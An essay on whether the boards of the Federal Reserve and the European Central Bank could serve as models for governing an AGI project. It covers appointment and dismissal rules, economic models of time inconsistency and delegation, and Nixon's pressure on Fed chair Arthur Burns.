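# Central bank boards as a model for governing an AGI project

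## How the Federal Reserve Board and the ECB Governing Council are set up

A central bank is a public institution that issues a country's money and influences its interest rates. The United States has the Federal Reserve (the Fed), and the countries that use the euro share the European Central Bank (ECB). Appointed boards run both, and elected politicians have little day-to-day control over them. The US president cannot order the Fed to change an interest rate or lawfully dismiss its members for setting it. The boards must still pursue goals set by law and explain their decisions in public.

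A legislature might be able to model the board of an AGI project on the board of a central bank. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, and an AGI project is any public or private organisation building it. The board would need protection from politicians who might want to use the system for their own ends and from owners who might want to sell it too early. The public would still need a way to hold the board to account, especially if the project became dominant, meaning that no rival could match it. Central banks are the obvious precedent. They have worked for decades with insulated boards, meaning that politicians and owners cannot direct or dismiss the members at will, and their rules are set out in public statutes and treaties.

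### What a central bank does with an interest rate

The Fed's main tool is the federal funds rate, the rate at which banks lend to each other overnight. Banks keep deposits at the Fed, called reserves, and the Fed pays interest on them. A bank has little reason to lend at a lower rate than the Fed pays, so when the Fed raises the rate on reserves, the federal funds rate rises too.

The Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy*, a guide for the general public, explains how a change in the Fed's policy rate affects the economy. Rates on short-term business loans, government bills and floating-rate mortgages move almost at once. Longer-term rates, which matter more to someone buying a house or building a factory, depend on what lenders expect the Fed to do over the whole life of the loan. When borrowing becomes more expensive, households put off large purchases, some investments stop being worthwhile,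 and share prices tend to fall, which makes shareholders spend less. Demand drops relative to what the economy can produce, and inflation slows. A rate cut has the opposite effects. Because a rate rise that slows inflation also leads to job losses, politicians care a good deal about who sets rates.

### The Fed

Seven governors head the Federal Reserve System. Under Section 10 of the Federal Reserve Act, the president appoints them to fourteen-year terms with the Senate's consent. The president picks one of them to serve as chair for four years, again with the Senate's consent. The chair's term does not coincide with the president's. Kevin Warsh became chair in May 2026, and his term runs until May 2030, sixteen months into the next presidency.

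A governor whose term expires stays until a successor takes over, and the president cannot appoint an acting governor in the meantime, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve Board* (2026). The old governor can therefore keep the seat if the Senate refuses to confirm a nominee. The president may remove a governor only "for cause". The Act does not define the phrase, but in June 2026 the Supreme Court read it in *Trump v. Cook* (2026) as setting a substantial threshold.

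The Board's funding also protects its independence. Congress controls most agencies through yearly appropriations, but the Board covers its costs by a levy on the twelve regional Reserve Banks, and the Act declares that the proceeds are not government funds. Section 10 also protects the Board from the industry that the Fed supervises. Governors may not hold bank shares or bank office, and for two years after leaving they may not work for a member bank unless they have served their full term. An AGI board would need rules like those in Section 10 at least as much as protection from government, since the project's owners could put as much pressure on it as any government could.

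The governors set interest rates together with representatives of the regional Reserve Banks on the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC). Under the Federal Reserve's *Section 12A. Federal Open Market Committee*, the committee consists of the seven governors and five Reserve Bank representatives. New York always has one of the five seats, and the other eleven banks rotate through the remaining four. The banks' boards of directors elect these representatives, so five of the twelve votes belong to people whom no elected official appointed. The governors have a majority when all seats are full, but for much of 2018 four governorships were vacant, which left the Reserve Banks with five of the eight votes.

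### The ECB

The ECB's main decision-making body is the Governing Council, which consists of the six members of the Executive Board and the governors of the euro countries' national central banks. The governors take turns voting. The Council's legal basis is the EU treaty and a protocol to it. EUR-Lex's *Statute of the European System of Central Banks* (2016) gives the full text of the protocol.

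The European Council, made up of the member states' leaders, appoints the Executive Board by qualified majority for non-renewable eight-year terms. Each country chooses its own national governor for at least five years. A single government can therefore choose only a small part of the Governing Council, regardless of when its elections fall.

Article 7 of the Statute, which repeats Article 130 of the treaty, forbids members of the Council to seek or take instructions from EU institutions, governments or anyone else, and bars governments from trying to influence them. Section 10 of the Federal Reserve Act has no comparable rule. One of its clauses, unchanged since 1922, puts the Board's powers under the Treasury Secretary's control wherever they conflict with the Secretary's own.

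Dismissal is harder too. Only the EU's Court of Justice can remove an Executive Board member. It can do so only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions of the job, and only if the Governing Council or the Executive Board applies for it. Governments cannot start the procedure. Angela Knight, a British Treasury minister, confirmed this to Parliament in 1996 (Hansard, *European Central Bank*). National governors are slightly easier to dismiss because their own state can do it on the same two grounds, but the governor or the Governing Council can then challenge the decision in the Court.

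| | Federal Reserve | European Central Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets interest rates | FOMC: seven governors and five Reserve Bank representatives | Governing Council: six Executive Board members and the national governors |
| Who appoints them | President and Senate; Reserve Bank directors | European Council; each euro country |
| Length of term | 14 years; chair 4 years | Executive Board 8 years; national governors at least 5 |
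| Second term | Not after a full term; the chair's is renewable | None on the Executive Board |
| Dismissal of core members | By the president, for cause | By the Court of Justice, at the bank's own request |
| Source of money | Levy on the Reserve Banks | Capital from the national central banks |
| Goal in law | Maximum employment, stable prices, moderate long-term interest rates | Price stability first, other EU economic aims second |
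| How to change the design | Ordinary statute | Treaty change that every member state ratifies |

### Who chooses the goal

Economists distinguish two kinds of independence. Goal independence is the freedom to choose the objective, such as an inflation target. Instrument independence is the freedom to choose how to reach a given objective, for example by changing interest rates.

Both banks clearly have the second kind, and both have more of the first than their founding laws suggest. Congress wrote the Fed's three goals into the Act in 1977, but the Federal Reserve's *Section 2A. Monetary policy objectives* attaches no figure to any of them. The FOMC defined "stable prices" as inflation of 2 per cent a year on a particular index of consumer spending, and it has declined to set a number for employment. In Europe, the treaty ranks price stability above everything else but doesn't define it.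 Banka Slovenije's *Monetary policy* sets out the working definition on behalf of the euro area's central banks as inflation of 2 per cent over the medium term, with misses above and below equally unwelcome.

In the United Kingdom, by contrast, the Bank of England Act 1998 has the Treasury set the inflation target, currently 2 per cent, and the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee choose the interest rate. A minister can change the target without changing the committee, and the committee cannot redefine the target to make its record look better. For an AGI board, this division matters more than how long its members serve. "Keep the system safe" is much closer to "stable prices" than to "2 per cent". Somebody would have to turn it into thresholds and tests, and if the board did so, it would be choosing its own goal.

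Instrument independence can also give a board a wide choice of methods, even when its goal is narrow. Between September 2007 and December 2008, the FOMC cut its rate from 5.25 per cent to nearly zero. With little room left to cut, it turned to other means, including buying roughly $3.7 trillion of securities over six years. Article 20 of the ECB's Statute lets the Governing Council adopt other methods of monetary control by a two-thirds vote.

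In the debates before the 1977 law, Congress considered giving the Fed less independence. Senator Hubert Humphrey wanted explicit employment targets and a larger role for the executive in monetary policy (Richmond Fed, 2011). The amendment that passed set only the three broad goals.

### How long a president needs to fill the Board

Staggered terms end on different dates so that no government fills a whole board at once. If a board has *n* seats with evenly spaced terms of *T* years, one seat opens every *T/n* years. A government that needs *m* seats for a majority must wait between (*m* − 1)*T/n* and *mT/n* years, depending on when in the cycle it takes office.

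The Fed's board has seven seats with staggered 14-year terms, so one seat opens every two years. Terms expire on 31 January of even-numbered years, according to the Federal Reserve's *The Three Key System Entities*, and presidents take office on 20 January of odd-numbered years. The first seat therefore opens a year into a presidency and the second after three years, which gives a president two scheduled appointments per term. The fourth, which completes a majority, opens after seven years, in the last year of a second term.

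Presidents rarely wait that long, because governors leave early. Since 1936 their mean service has been 6.8 years and the median 5.2, by the Congressional Research Service's count. Replacing 14 with 6.8 in the formula gives about one opening a year and a majority after roughly three to four years. The dates in the Federal Reserve's *Board of Governors Members, 1914-Present* support this estimate, though the time varies widely between presidents. George W. Bush inherited two vacancies and had put four new governors, a majority, on the Board within nineteen months. Jimmy Carter needed thirty months, helped by three resignations and a death, and Joe Biden thirty-two. Barack Obama took forty months and Donald Trump, in his first term, forty-seven. Bill Clinton and Ronald Reagan each needed about five years. Among the presidents from Carter to Biden, only George H. W. Bush, who served a single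 term, never reached four.

These figures overstate a president's control, because appointees are not subordinates and four governors have only four of the twelve votes on the FOMC. But they do show that a fourteen-year term means little when the typical governor stays for five years. The Act's one reward for serving a full term, the freedom to take a bank job straight afterwards, has evidently not been enough to keep governors from leaving early.

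Board members who are protected from dismissal can still be pressured into leaving. Thomas McCabe, the Fed's chair from 1948, had to resign in 1951 over policy differences, according to the Congressional Research Service (2017). In 2011 France and Italy tried to get Lorenzo Bini Smaghi, an Italian member of the ECB's Executive Board, to step down early. The ECB responded, in a statement carried by ForexLive, that the treaty set his term at eight years, but he still left at the end of that year.

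The ECB limits what any one government gains from a member's early exit by sharing appointments among governments. In the United States the second safeguard is the Senate, but its protection depends heavily on luck, as the autumn of 2026 shows. Trump appointed three of the seven sitting governors, so one more vacancy could give him a majority. Jerome Powell, whose term as chair ended in May, has stayed on as an ordinary governor, which former chairs rarely do. After the Democrats won the Senate in November, Irwin (2026) judged in *Trump can't pack the Fed board with allies now* that they would probably block any replacement they thought too close to the White House. If the president's party had kept the Senate, the staggered terms would have done little more to stop him from gaining a majority.

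### How hard each design is to undo

All of the Fed's protections rest on an ordinary statute. Congress can change it by a majority in each house with the president's signature, or by two thirds of each house over a veto. The Federal Reserve's *Section 31. Reservation of right to amend* reproduces the last sentence of the original Federal Reserve Act, "The right to amend, alter, or repeal this Act is hereby expressly reserved."

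Congress has used that right often. Governors' terms began at ten years, rose to twelve in 1933 and reached fourteen under the Banking Act of 1935. Until that Act took effect, the Treasury Secretary chaired the Board. The Act removed him and gave the Fed much of its present independence, but it did so by ending the terms of every sitting member on 1 February 1936. Two of the members who lost their seats, George James and Adolph Miller, had been reappointed in 1931 and 1934 and had years left in their terms. By the summer, Franklin Roosevelt had appointed all seven members of the new Board. No president could lawfully have cleared the Board that way without an act of Congress.

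A charter with an end date gives a central bank weaker protection. The Fed's two predecessors in the early republic held charters that lapsed unless Congress renewed them. Congress let the first expire in 1811, and the second lapsed after Andrew Jackson vetoed its renewal in 1832. Supporters of those banks had to win a new vote to keep the charters in force, whereas under the present Act the Fed continues unless its opponents win a vote to end it.

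The ECB is at the other extreme. Only a treaty revision can change the articles of its Statute on independence, appointment and dismissal, and every member state must agree to and ratify such a revision under Article 48 of the Treaty on European Union. Article 40 of the Statute lets the European Parliament and the Council amend some other provisions through ordinary EU legislation, on such matters as statistics, market operations and accounting. A national parliament also cannot weaken its own central bank governor's tenure, because the EU treaties require each state to keep its central bank law compatible with the Statute.

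If a legislature created an AGI board by ordinary statute, it could in principle take back the board's power within a session, even if the majority only wanted control of the system for itself. A treaty would stop such a majority, but it would also keep a badly written mandate in force until every member state agreed to change it. That is a serious drawback because nobody has yet settled how to define an AGI project's goal.

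## Economic models of why governments tie their own hands

Congress and the EU's member states chose to give up day-to-day control of interest rates. Economists usually explain that choice by time inconsistency, in which the best promise to make today becomes tempting to break later. Kydland and Prescott set out the problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), one of the two articles that won them the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics.

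One of their examples is a flood plain. A government wants nobody to build there, so it announces that it will never pay for dams. If people believed the announcement, they would build elsewhere. But they expect that once the houses are standing, the government will find it best to protect them, so they build there and the government pays for the dams. Patents raise the same difficulty. Once an invention exists, society gains most by letting everyone copy it, but few people would invest in inventing if they expected that.

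Kydland and Prescott stressed that the policymakers in these stories are neither stupid nor evil, and that they take the whole future into account. They go wrong only because people act on what they expect the government to do later. Stokey (2003) pointed out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" after Twenty-five Years* that the problem arises even in a society of identical households, whose interests don't conflict.

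An AI developer that promises to withhold a model if it fails a safety test could face the same problem. The promise can help the developer win permission to build or persuade rivals to slow down, but it becomes hard to keep once the model exists.

### The inflation example

Firms and workers agree on wages in advance, with some rate of inflation in mind. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper relative to the prices firms charge, so firms hire more people and produce more. The gain lasts only until wages catch up. A central bank can therefore raise output only by creating more inflation than people expected.

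Barro and Gordon (1981), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model*, worked out what happens when everybody understands this. A common version of the model gives the central bank the loss function

L = ½π² + ½λ(b(π − πᵉ) − k)²

- L is the harm to society, which the bank tries to make as small as possible.
- π is inflation in per cent a year. The ideal rate is zero, for simplicity.
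- πᵉ is the inflation that people expected when they agreed on wages.
- b is the extra output, in per cent, from each point of unexpected inflation.
- k is how far society would like output to exceed its natural level, the level it reaches when inflation surprises nobody.
- λ is the weight on output relative to inflation.

Barro and Gordon argued that society wants more output than the economy naturally produces because income taxes and unemployment benefits lead people to work less than would be best for everyone together. Their later paper, *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (1983), added a second temptation, the government's own debt. The US government owed about $1 trillion in 1981, so one percentage point of surprise inflation would have cut the real value of its debt by about $10 billion, compared with the $8 billion it earned that year from creating money.

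The bank chooses π after the public has settled on πᵉ. It does best where a little more inflation would neither raise nor lower the loss, so the derivative of L with respect to π is zero:

π + λb(b(π − πᵉ) − k) = 0

The public can solve this equation too, so it expects exactly the inflation that the bank will choose. With πᵉ = π the surprise disappears, and the equation reduces to

π = λbk

Output is at its natural level, as it would have been with zero inflation, so the bank's freedom to choose has produced only inflation of λbk.

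Suppose λ = 0.5, b = 1 and k = 4. Inflation is 0.5 × 1 × 4 = 2%. The loss is ½ × 2² = 2 for inflation plus ½ × 0.5 × 4² = 4 for the missing output, or 6 in total. If the bank could commit to zero inflation, the loss would be 4.

Just announcing zero inflation would not achieve this. If people believed the announcement, the bank would do best to create inflation of 1.33%, which would lower the loss to 2.67. People who foresaw that would expect 1.33%, and the bank would then prefer 1.78%. The process stops only at 2%, where the gain from a further surprise no longer outweighs the harm from the extra inflation. Suddenly delivering zero inflation when people expect 2% would not help either, because output would fall two points below its natural level and the loss would rise to 9.

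### Reputation as a substitute for rules

A central bank repeatedly chooses whether to keep its promises about inflation, so it may keep them in order to be believed next time. In Barro and Gordon's 1983 model, people trust the bank if it did what they expected in the previous period. If it cheats, they expect the discretionary inflation rate for one period and then trust it again.

With the numbers above, cheating lowers the bank's loss by 4 − 2.67 = 1.33 now and raises it by 6 − 4 = 2 in the next period. The bank keeps its promise if it gives the next period at least two thirds of the weight it gives the present. In Barro and Gordon's own loss function, however, the benefit of a surprise doesn't taper off as output rises. The gain from cheating then equals the later penalty before discounting, so a bank that discounts the future at all cannot sustain zero inflation, and reputation brings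 inflation only part of the way down.

A government close to an election gives little weight to the next period, whereas a central bank governor with ten years left should care about it a good deal. This is one reason to give the decision to someone with a long term. But concern for reputation can only restrain someone who has to make the same kind of decision again. If an AGI project's board made one irreversible decision to release a dominant system, the threat of losing the public's trust afterwards would do little to restrain the board.

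### A conservative banker or a contract

As their own remedy, Kydland and Prescott suggested that Congress legislate monetary and fiscal rules that would take effect only after two years. The delay would keep changes from taking people by surprise. The rules should also be simple, so that everyone could see when a policymaker departed from them, and hard to change except in an emergency.

A fixed rule works badly in events that its writers didn't foresee, so later economists looked for ways to keep some discretion. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation than society does. In the example, lowering the banker's weight on output from 0.5 to 0.25 would lower inflation from 2% to 1%.

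The drawback is that output becomes less stable. Suppose an oil shortage cuts output by 3 points after people have agreed on wages. A banker who shares society's weight of 0.5 lets inflation rise by one point, and output falls by 2 points. The conservative banker accepts less inflation, so output falls by 2.4 points. Rogoff concluded that the ideal banker gives inflation a large but finite extra weight.

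Walsh (1995), in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, found a way to avoid this trade-off, at least in theory. The government appoints a banker with ordinary preferences and ties the banker's reward to inflation. In the example, the penalty would be 2 for every point of inflation. Because the penalty for each extra point is the same in good times and bad, the contract removes the average inflation of 2% without changing the banker's response to an oil shortage.

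The table extends the example by adding random shocks to output, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 3 points.

| Who runs the bank | Average inflation | Fall in output after a 3-point shock | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banker with society's weight on output (0.5) | 2.0% | 2.0 points | 7.50 |
| Conservative banker (0.25) | 1.0% | 2.4 points | 6.12 |
| More conservative banker (0.15) | 0.6% | 2.6 points | 5.96 |
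| Banker who cares only about inflation (0) | 0% | 3.0 points | 6.25 |
| Banker with society's weight and Walsh's contract | 0% | 2.0 points | 5.50 |

Past a certain point, making the banker more conservative leaves society worse off. If the standard deviation of the shocks were above 4.9 points, society would do better with no delegation than with a banker who ignored output. An AGI board that gave safety more weight than the public does would be like Rogoff's banker. It would resist the temptation to release a system early, but would also be slower to release one that people urgently needed.

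No country pays its central bankers exactly as Walsh proposed. In his 1995 survey of reforms, *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability*, Walsh judged that New Zealand's system came closest, though it had hardly been tested at the time. Lars Svensson showed in *Optimal Inflation Targets, "Conservative" Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* that, in simple cases, an inflation target below the rate society wants can replicate Walsh's contract. The conservative banker may still be useful. According to Herrendorf and Lockwood, in *Rogoff's "conservative" central banker restored*, such a banker helps when the temptation varies over time in ways that the government cannot write into its instructions.

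### Which tasks to delegate

Tax policy also has many time-inconsistency problems, yet governments almost never hand it to independent boards. Alesina and Tabellini (2007), in *Bureaucrats or Politicians?*, asked what makes a task suitable for an unelected official. They left performance contracts out of their analysis because most public goals are too hard to measure. They noted that if perfect contracts were possible, society would do best to give every task to unelected officials, which no country comes close to doing.

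In their model, a policy's outcome depends on ability, effort and luck. Officials want professional peers to think they are able, because their careers or their pride depend on it. Politicians want to do just well enough to be re-elected. When people are very unsure how able a policymaker is, a good result is strong evidence of ability, so officials work harder to produce one. Politicians work less hard, because their re-election depends more on ability, which they cannot change.

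For example, suppose ability and luck each account for half of the variation in outcomes. If the variance of ability then quadruples, ability's share rises to four fifths, and an official's reward for extra effort rises from 0.5 to 0.8. A politician's reward for extra effort falls by more than a third. In the model, officials are therefore the better choice for technical work where competence varies widely, such as monetary policy. Difficulty in observing results weakens the incentives of both, so it isn't a reason to choose either.

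Redistribution is different because a politician who has to divide a cake among three voters can give half each to two and nothing to the third. The two beneficiaries then have a reason to keep the politician in office even after a mediocre performance. Voters who did not yet know which group they would be in would prefer an official who had clear instructions to be fair and followed them. If the official's choices were arbitrary, cautious voters would prefer the politician, who at least has to please a majority. Politicians would rather keep the task, which may explain why boards rarely control taxes.

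An earlier version of the work, Alesina and Tabellini (2004), adds that politicians are the better choice when flexibility matters and when a policy requires compensating the losers, while officials are better when small, powerful groups have a large stake in the outcome.

An AGI project would combine both kinds of task. Judging whether an AI model is dangerous is technical work in which competence varies widely, and the companies that build the models have a great deal at stake. Deciding who gets access to a dominant system, and who receives the income from it, is redistribution on a very large scale. The economic model therefore supports an insulated board for safety judgements, but gives much less support for letting the same board divide the gains. Career incentives pose a further problem, because the peers best able to judge board members, and most likely to hire them afterwards, would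 often work for AI companies and might reward members for being easy to work with rather than for competence.

### Can a government bind itself?

McCallum (1995), in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*, objected that a contract between a government and its central bank merely relocates the problem. Suppose the government promises to enforce Walsh's penalty, and people believe it and agree on wages that assume no inflation. The government then faces the same temptation the bank did. If it waives the penalty, the bank will create inflation of 1.33% and the loss will fall from 4 to 2.67. People can predict this, so they have no reason to believe the promise. The objection applies equally to Rogoff's banker if the government can overrule or replace the banker at will.

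The objection is correct that delegation alone doesn't create commitment. But changing a bank's instructions or leadership is usually slower and more public than changing an interest rate, and in the models the government has to be bound only for as long as wage agreements last. In the example, delegation works if the government would lose more by taking the power back than the 1.33 it could gain. The legal differences between the Fed and the ECB therefore matter to the theory too, because they determine how large that loss would be.

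### Are central bankers really tempted?

McCallum's other objection was that a central bank need not give in to the temptation even if nothing binds it. It can respond to recessions and still keep average inflation low by not trying to hold output above its natural level. Alan Blinder, an economist who was the Fed's vice chair from 1994 to 1996, argued from experience that central bankers behave this way and do not try to get the extra output that the models assume they want. In the formula, that would make both k and the inflation bias zero.

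The more recent *Monetary Policy without Commitment*, by Afrouzi, Halac, Rogoff and colleagues, finds the same problem in a modern model in which firms change their prices only occasionally. In the model, a lasting rise in the distortions that discourage work permanently raises inflation when the central bank can't commit itself, and the loss of welfare is large. This result addresses doubts about the old model's simplicity, but not Blinder's objection, which was about what central bankers want.

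A better reply is that Blinder was describing officials who were already insulated, so his account is weak evidence of what elected politicians would do in their place. McCallum himself supports independence for a reason that does not depend on tricking anyone. *The Rationale for Independent Monetary Policy* (McCallum, 2010) observes that lower interest rates begin to raise output and employment within two or three months, while inflation follows after one or two years. An impatient policymaker will therefore tend to favour inflationary policy, and politicians have reason to be impatient. This argument carries over to AI more easily than the original one, because revenue and prestige from releasing a system arrive at once, while some of the harm may take years to appear.

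Policymakers may also fail because they misunderstand the economy. In *Institutions for Monetary Stability*, Christina and David Romer criticised earlier designs for assuming that inflation bias was the main problem. They wanted specialists in charge, free to choose both goals and methods so that they could apply new research quickly, with a board of trustees between them and the politicians. The science of AGI safety is young, so ignorance may well be as dangerous as temptation. But the Romers would give specialists goal independence, the part of a central bank's freedom that is hardest to reconcile with democratic control.

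### Who defends an independent board

The models treat central bank independence as good for everybody, which makes it hard to explain why only some countries adopted it. Posen (1995), in *Declarations Are Not Enough*, argued that independence reflects the interests of groups that dislike inflation, above all banks and other financial firms. Bringing inflation down puts people out of work, and independent central banks had not managed to do it with fewer job losses. A law alone will not protect the central bank when those job losses come, so it also needs political allies.

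Posen built an index of how effectively a country's financial sector could oppose inflation. A country scored higher if its banks could also deal in securities or insurance, if an agency other than the central bank supervised them, if it had a federal constitution and if its parliament had few parties. Across 17 rich countries from 1950 to 1989, those with higher scores tended to have more independent central banks and lower inflation. Once Posen took the index into account, legal independence no longer predicted inflation. These are correlations among a small number of countries, and other features of those countries might explain them.

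Palley (2019) takes the argument further in *Central Bank Independence*, calling independence a product of neoliberal economics that serves neoliberal interests. The Mercatus Center's *The Myth of Central Bank Independence* cites Japan, which had stable prices for years under a central bank with very little legal independence, and suggests that the priority a society gives to price stability matters more than the bank's legal status.

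Posen still saw a role for central bank independence, because opponents of inflation need a central bank to carry out the policy, and the central bank needs them to defend it. An AGI board would have trouble finding such an ally. Banks lose money when inflation rises, so the industry closest to the central bank has a reason to support its mandate. But AI companies and their investors would often profit from faster release, and the people who would benefit most from caution are a large, unorganised public.

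### The conditions the models need

Walsh's contract works only if the government knows how strong the temptation it is trying to offset is. The right penalty is λbk, so the government has to know all three terms. If k were 2 instead of 4, the penalty of 2 would be twice as large as it should be and would push prices down by 1% a year. With AGI, the temptations are fairly clear (profit, rivalry with other developers and political power), but nobody has estimated their size. A board could easily end up too weak to resist them or so cautious that it blocked useful systems.

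The outcome also has to be observable. People can check the inflation rate every month, which lets them punish a broken promise, enforce a contract or judge an official's ability. An AGI board might go years without an accident because it was careful or lucky, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which.

Finally, whoever delegated the power has to stand to lose more than they would gain by taking it back. This is fairly easy to arrange in monetary policy, because the gain comes from surprise, and a two-year delay before rule changes take effect, like the one Kydland and Prescott proposed, would destroy most of it. Control of a dominant AI system would still be worth having after two years' notice, so a delay would give opponents time to organise but would barely reduce the temptation. The legal barriers would therefore have to be much higher than those around a central bank.

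## What the archives show about Nixon's pressure on Arthur Burns

In the run-up to the 1972 election, President Richard Nixon pressed the Fed's chair, Arthur Burns, to make credit cheaper, and the Fed did so. This was informal pressure, an attempt to influence a board without using any legal power over it. Nixon dismissed no Fed governor and got no law through Congress to weaken the Fed. Informal pressure usually leaves few records, but Nixon secretly taped his conversations and Burns kept a journal.

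*How Richard Nixon Pressured Arthur Burns* (Abrams 2006) transcribes Nixon's tapes from October 1971 onwards. No official transcripts exist, and many of the recordings are garbled, though the telephone calls are clear. Burns's journal became public in 2008, and the historian Robert Ferrell published it in 2010. It fills two notebooks with sporadic entries in handwriting that is very hard to read, according to the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *The Arthur Burns Journals Online*. It has no entries from December 1971, when the Fed made its most disputed decision.

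### A friend at the Fed

Burns was an authority on business cycles who had chaired President Eisenhower's Council of Economic Advisers. In March 1960 he warned Nixon, then vice president and about to run for president, that the economy would probably dip before November. He urged easier credit and more defence spending, but Eisenhower's cabinet would not act without signs of a major recession. Unemployment rose, and Nixon lost to John F. Kennedy. Nixon told the story in his 1962 book *Six Crises*, and his adviser Herbert Stein later confirmed that Nixon partly blamed the defeat on unemployment.

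Nixon nominated Burns as Fed chair in October 1969. In his memoirs, the White House aide John Ehrlichman described a meeting that month in which Nixon said he was counting on Burns to keep the country out of a recession. Nixon spoke of "the myth of the autonomous Fed" and suggested that Burns send messages through Ehrlichman, because appearances would be important. According to Financial History (2019), Nixon said in public that he respected the Fed's independence but would convey his strong views to the chair. At the swearing-in, according to Time magazine, he said he hoped that "independently he will conclude that my views are the ones that should be followed".

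At first Burns kept his distance from Nixon. In November 1970 he turned down the post of Treasury Secretary, partly because he valued his independence. He wrote that month that he was not ready to be the president's pupil or functionary (*Transcript of Arthur F. Burns' Handwritten Journals*).

### Private meetings and planted stories

On 5 March 1971 Nixon told his economic officials to sound cheerful about bad news and raged at Burns for wanting to be independent. Burns wrote afterwards that the president would "do anything to be reelected" and resolved to stand firm.

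Two weeks later Burns saw Nixon alone, having heard from a journalist that White House aides were out to get him. He told Nixon that hostile press stories would not influence the Fed. But he also said that doing right by the economy had never conflicted with serving Nixon's political interests. He then made a promise that no independent central banker should make, which was to tell Nixon at once if such a conflict arose so that they could look for a solution together.

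The hostile stories stopped for a while, but by the summer of 1971 Nixon and Burns were quarrelling over wages and prices. Burns had been calling since May 1970 for an incomes policy, in which the government restrains wages and prices directly. On 28 June 1971 Nixon and his Treasury Secretary, John Connally, told Burns to stop contradicting the administration in public, and he refused.

In July the White House planted a false story that Burns wanted a large pay rise. Burns said he had refused one, and the Nixon speechwriter William Safire recalled that Burns had even suggested a pay cut. Burns traced the story to a press officer working for Charles Colson, one of Nixon's political aides. Another leak was that Nixon might expand the Board from seven members to fourteen and place the Fed under the White House. Nixon denied the pay story at a press conference on 4 August, and the next day assured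 Burns that he did not intend to change the Fed's structure.

### The price freeze and the easing

In mid-August, after meeting with his economic advisers at Camp David, Nixon froze wages and prices for 90 days and stopped foreign governments from exchanging dollars for gold. Burns argued against the gold decision but supported the rest. He thought Nixon's motive was mainly, if not entirely, political. Nixon expected the price controls to fail, according to the University of Delaware's *Nixon tapes research unearths economic surprises*. But while the controls lasted, they kept easier money from showing up in the inflation figures.

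On 10 October Burns told Nixon that banks had plenty of money to lend and that he expected a recovery. Nixon said that talk of too much liquidity was "just bullshit". In early November he sent Burns a stern letter predicting disaster unless the money supply grew. A friend warned Burns that the White House planned to blame the Fed if the recovery failed, and that Nixon was asking his Wall Street supporters to write to Burns demanding easier money. Two of the men the White House approached called Burns and told him. On 5 November Burns assured Nixon that the Fed would not let the money supply fall, and in the same conversation they discussed how to manipulate government spending for the election.

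The Fed cut its discount rate, the rate at which it lends to banks, on 10 November and again on 10 December, and Burns phoned Nixon with the news each time. In the second call, Burns said he had made the cut to put the FOMC "on notice" that he wanted "more aggressive steps" at its meeting four days later, and Nixon replied, "Just kick 'em in the rump a little."

On 14 December the FOMC voted unanimously for an easier policy, but its records, which Abrams quotes, show considerable reluctance. One governor, J. L. Robertson, had "serious doubts". Alfred Hayes, the head of the New York Fed, was surprised that the Board had cut the discount rate just before a meeting at which the committee could have discussed it. Only four of the twelve Reserve Banks had adopted the new rate.

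By mid-February the federal funds rate had fallen to 3.43 per cent, from 5.32 per cent in October. Nixon still wasn't satisfied and told his aides that "war is going to be declared" if Burns did not come around. Later that day he told Burns that he didn't care what the Fed did in April. Anything it did then would take effect too late for the election.

Abrams reports that monetary policy did not come up on 29 September 1972, in Nixon and Burns's last taped private talk before the vote. But the archive's subject log for that conversation, the Richard Nixon Foundation's *Tape 788, Conversation 5 (788-005)*, lists discount rates and the money supply among the topics.

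The table gives Abrams's figures. M1 is roughly cash and checking accounts, and M2 adds savings deposits.

| | 1970 | 1971 | 1972 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal funds rate, 1 January | 8.71% | 4.82% | 4.05% |
| Unemployment, 1 January | 3.9% | 5.9% | 5.8% |
| M1 growth | 4.5% | 6.8% | 7.6% (first half, yearly rate) |
| M2 growth | 7.4% | 13.4% | 11.7% (first half, yearly rate) |
| Consumer price inflation | 5.3% | 3.3% | 3.6% |

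Inflation then rose to 9.6 per cent in 1973 and 11.8 per cent in 1974, and was still 6.7 per cent in 1975. Most of the fall in interest rates came in 1970, when the economy was in recession and the pressure on Burns was still mild. The suspicious drop, of nearly two points, came between October 1971 and February 1972, a year after the recession had ended. The Fed had begun to reverse it by election day, when the rate was back at 5.06 per cent. A year later it was 9.71 per cent.

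### The routes that the law left open

The law protected Burns from dismissal over policy, but it did not prohibit Nixon from telling him what to do. The ECB's Statute would make it illegal for a European leader to send letters like Nixon's.

Appointments gave Nixon another way to put pressure on Burns. In December 1971 his budget director, George Shultz, was pleased that they had talked to Burns about how the White House filled Board seats, "so that he sees that he doesn't have complete control". Burns cared a great deal about those seats, and in January 1972 he complained to Nixon about a governor, Andrew Brimmer. Nixon promised to do what he could to get rid of Brimmer, and they considered a post at the United Nations, then an embassy in Sweden or Austria. Brimmer's protection from dismissal worked, and he stayed on the Board until 1974, even though its chair was among the people trying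 to get around that protection.

A chair may also want another term. Christina and David Romer noted a claim that Burns kept policy unusually loose in early 1977 because he hoped the new president, Jimmy Carter, would reappoint him, though Carter did not.

An AGI board's charter could block some of these routes of influence, although it couldn't stop a chair from wanting a friend to win an election. It could make the chair's term non-renewable and require the board to publish its contacts with the government.

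### Did Burns give way?

The timing suggests that Burns gave in to Nixon's pressure. In October 1971 he was predicting a recovery, and two months later he was demanding aggressive steps from the FOMC, although unemployment had risen only from 5.8 to 6.0 per cent. Drechsel (2026), in *Political Pressure on the Fed*, reports that FOMC members cast 22 dissenting votes between Burns's arrival and the 1972 election, 20 of them for a tighter policy. Of the 17 dissents between the election and Nixon's resignation, 12 were for an easier policy. Burns knew the danger, having warned in a 1957 book that gradual inflation might gather momentum and end in depression. *The Political Business Cycle*, another paper based on the tapes, reports that Nixon knew it too and accepted the long-term harm to help his re-election.

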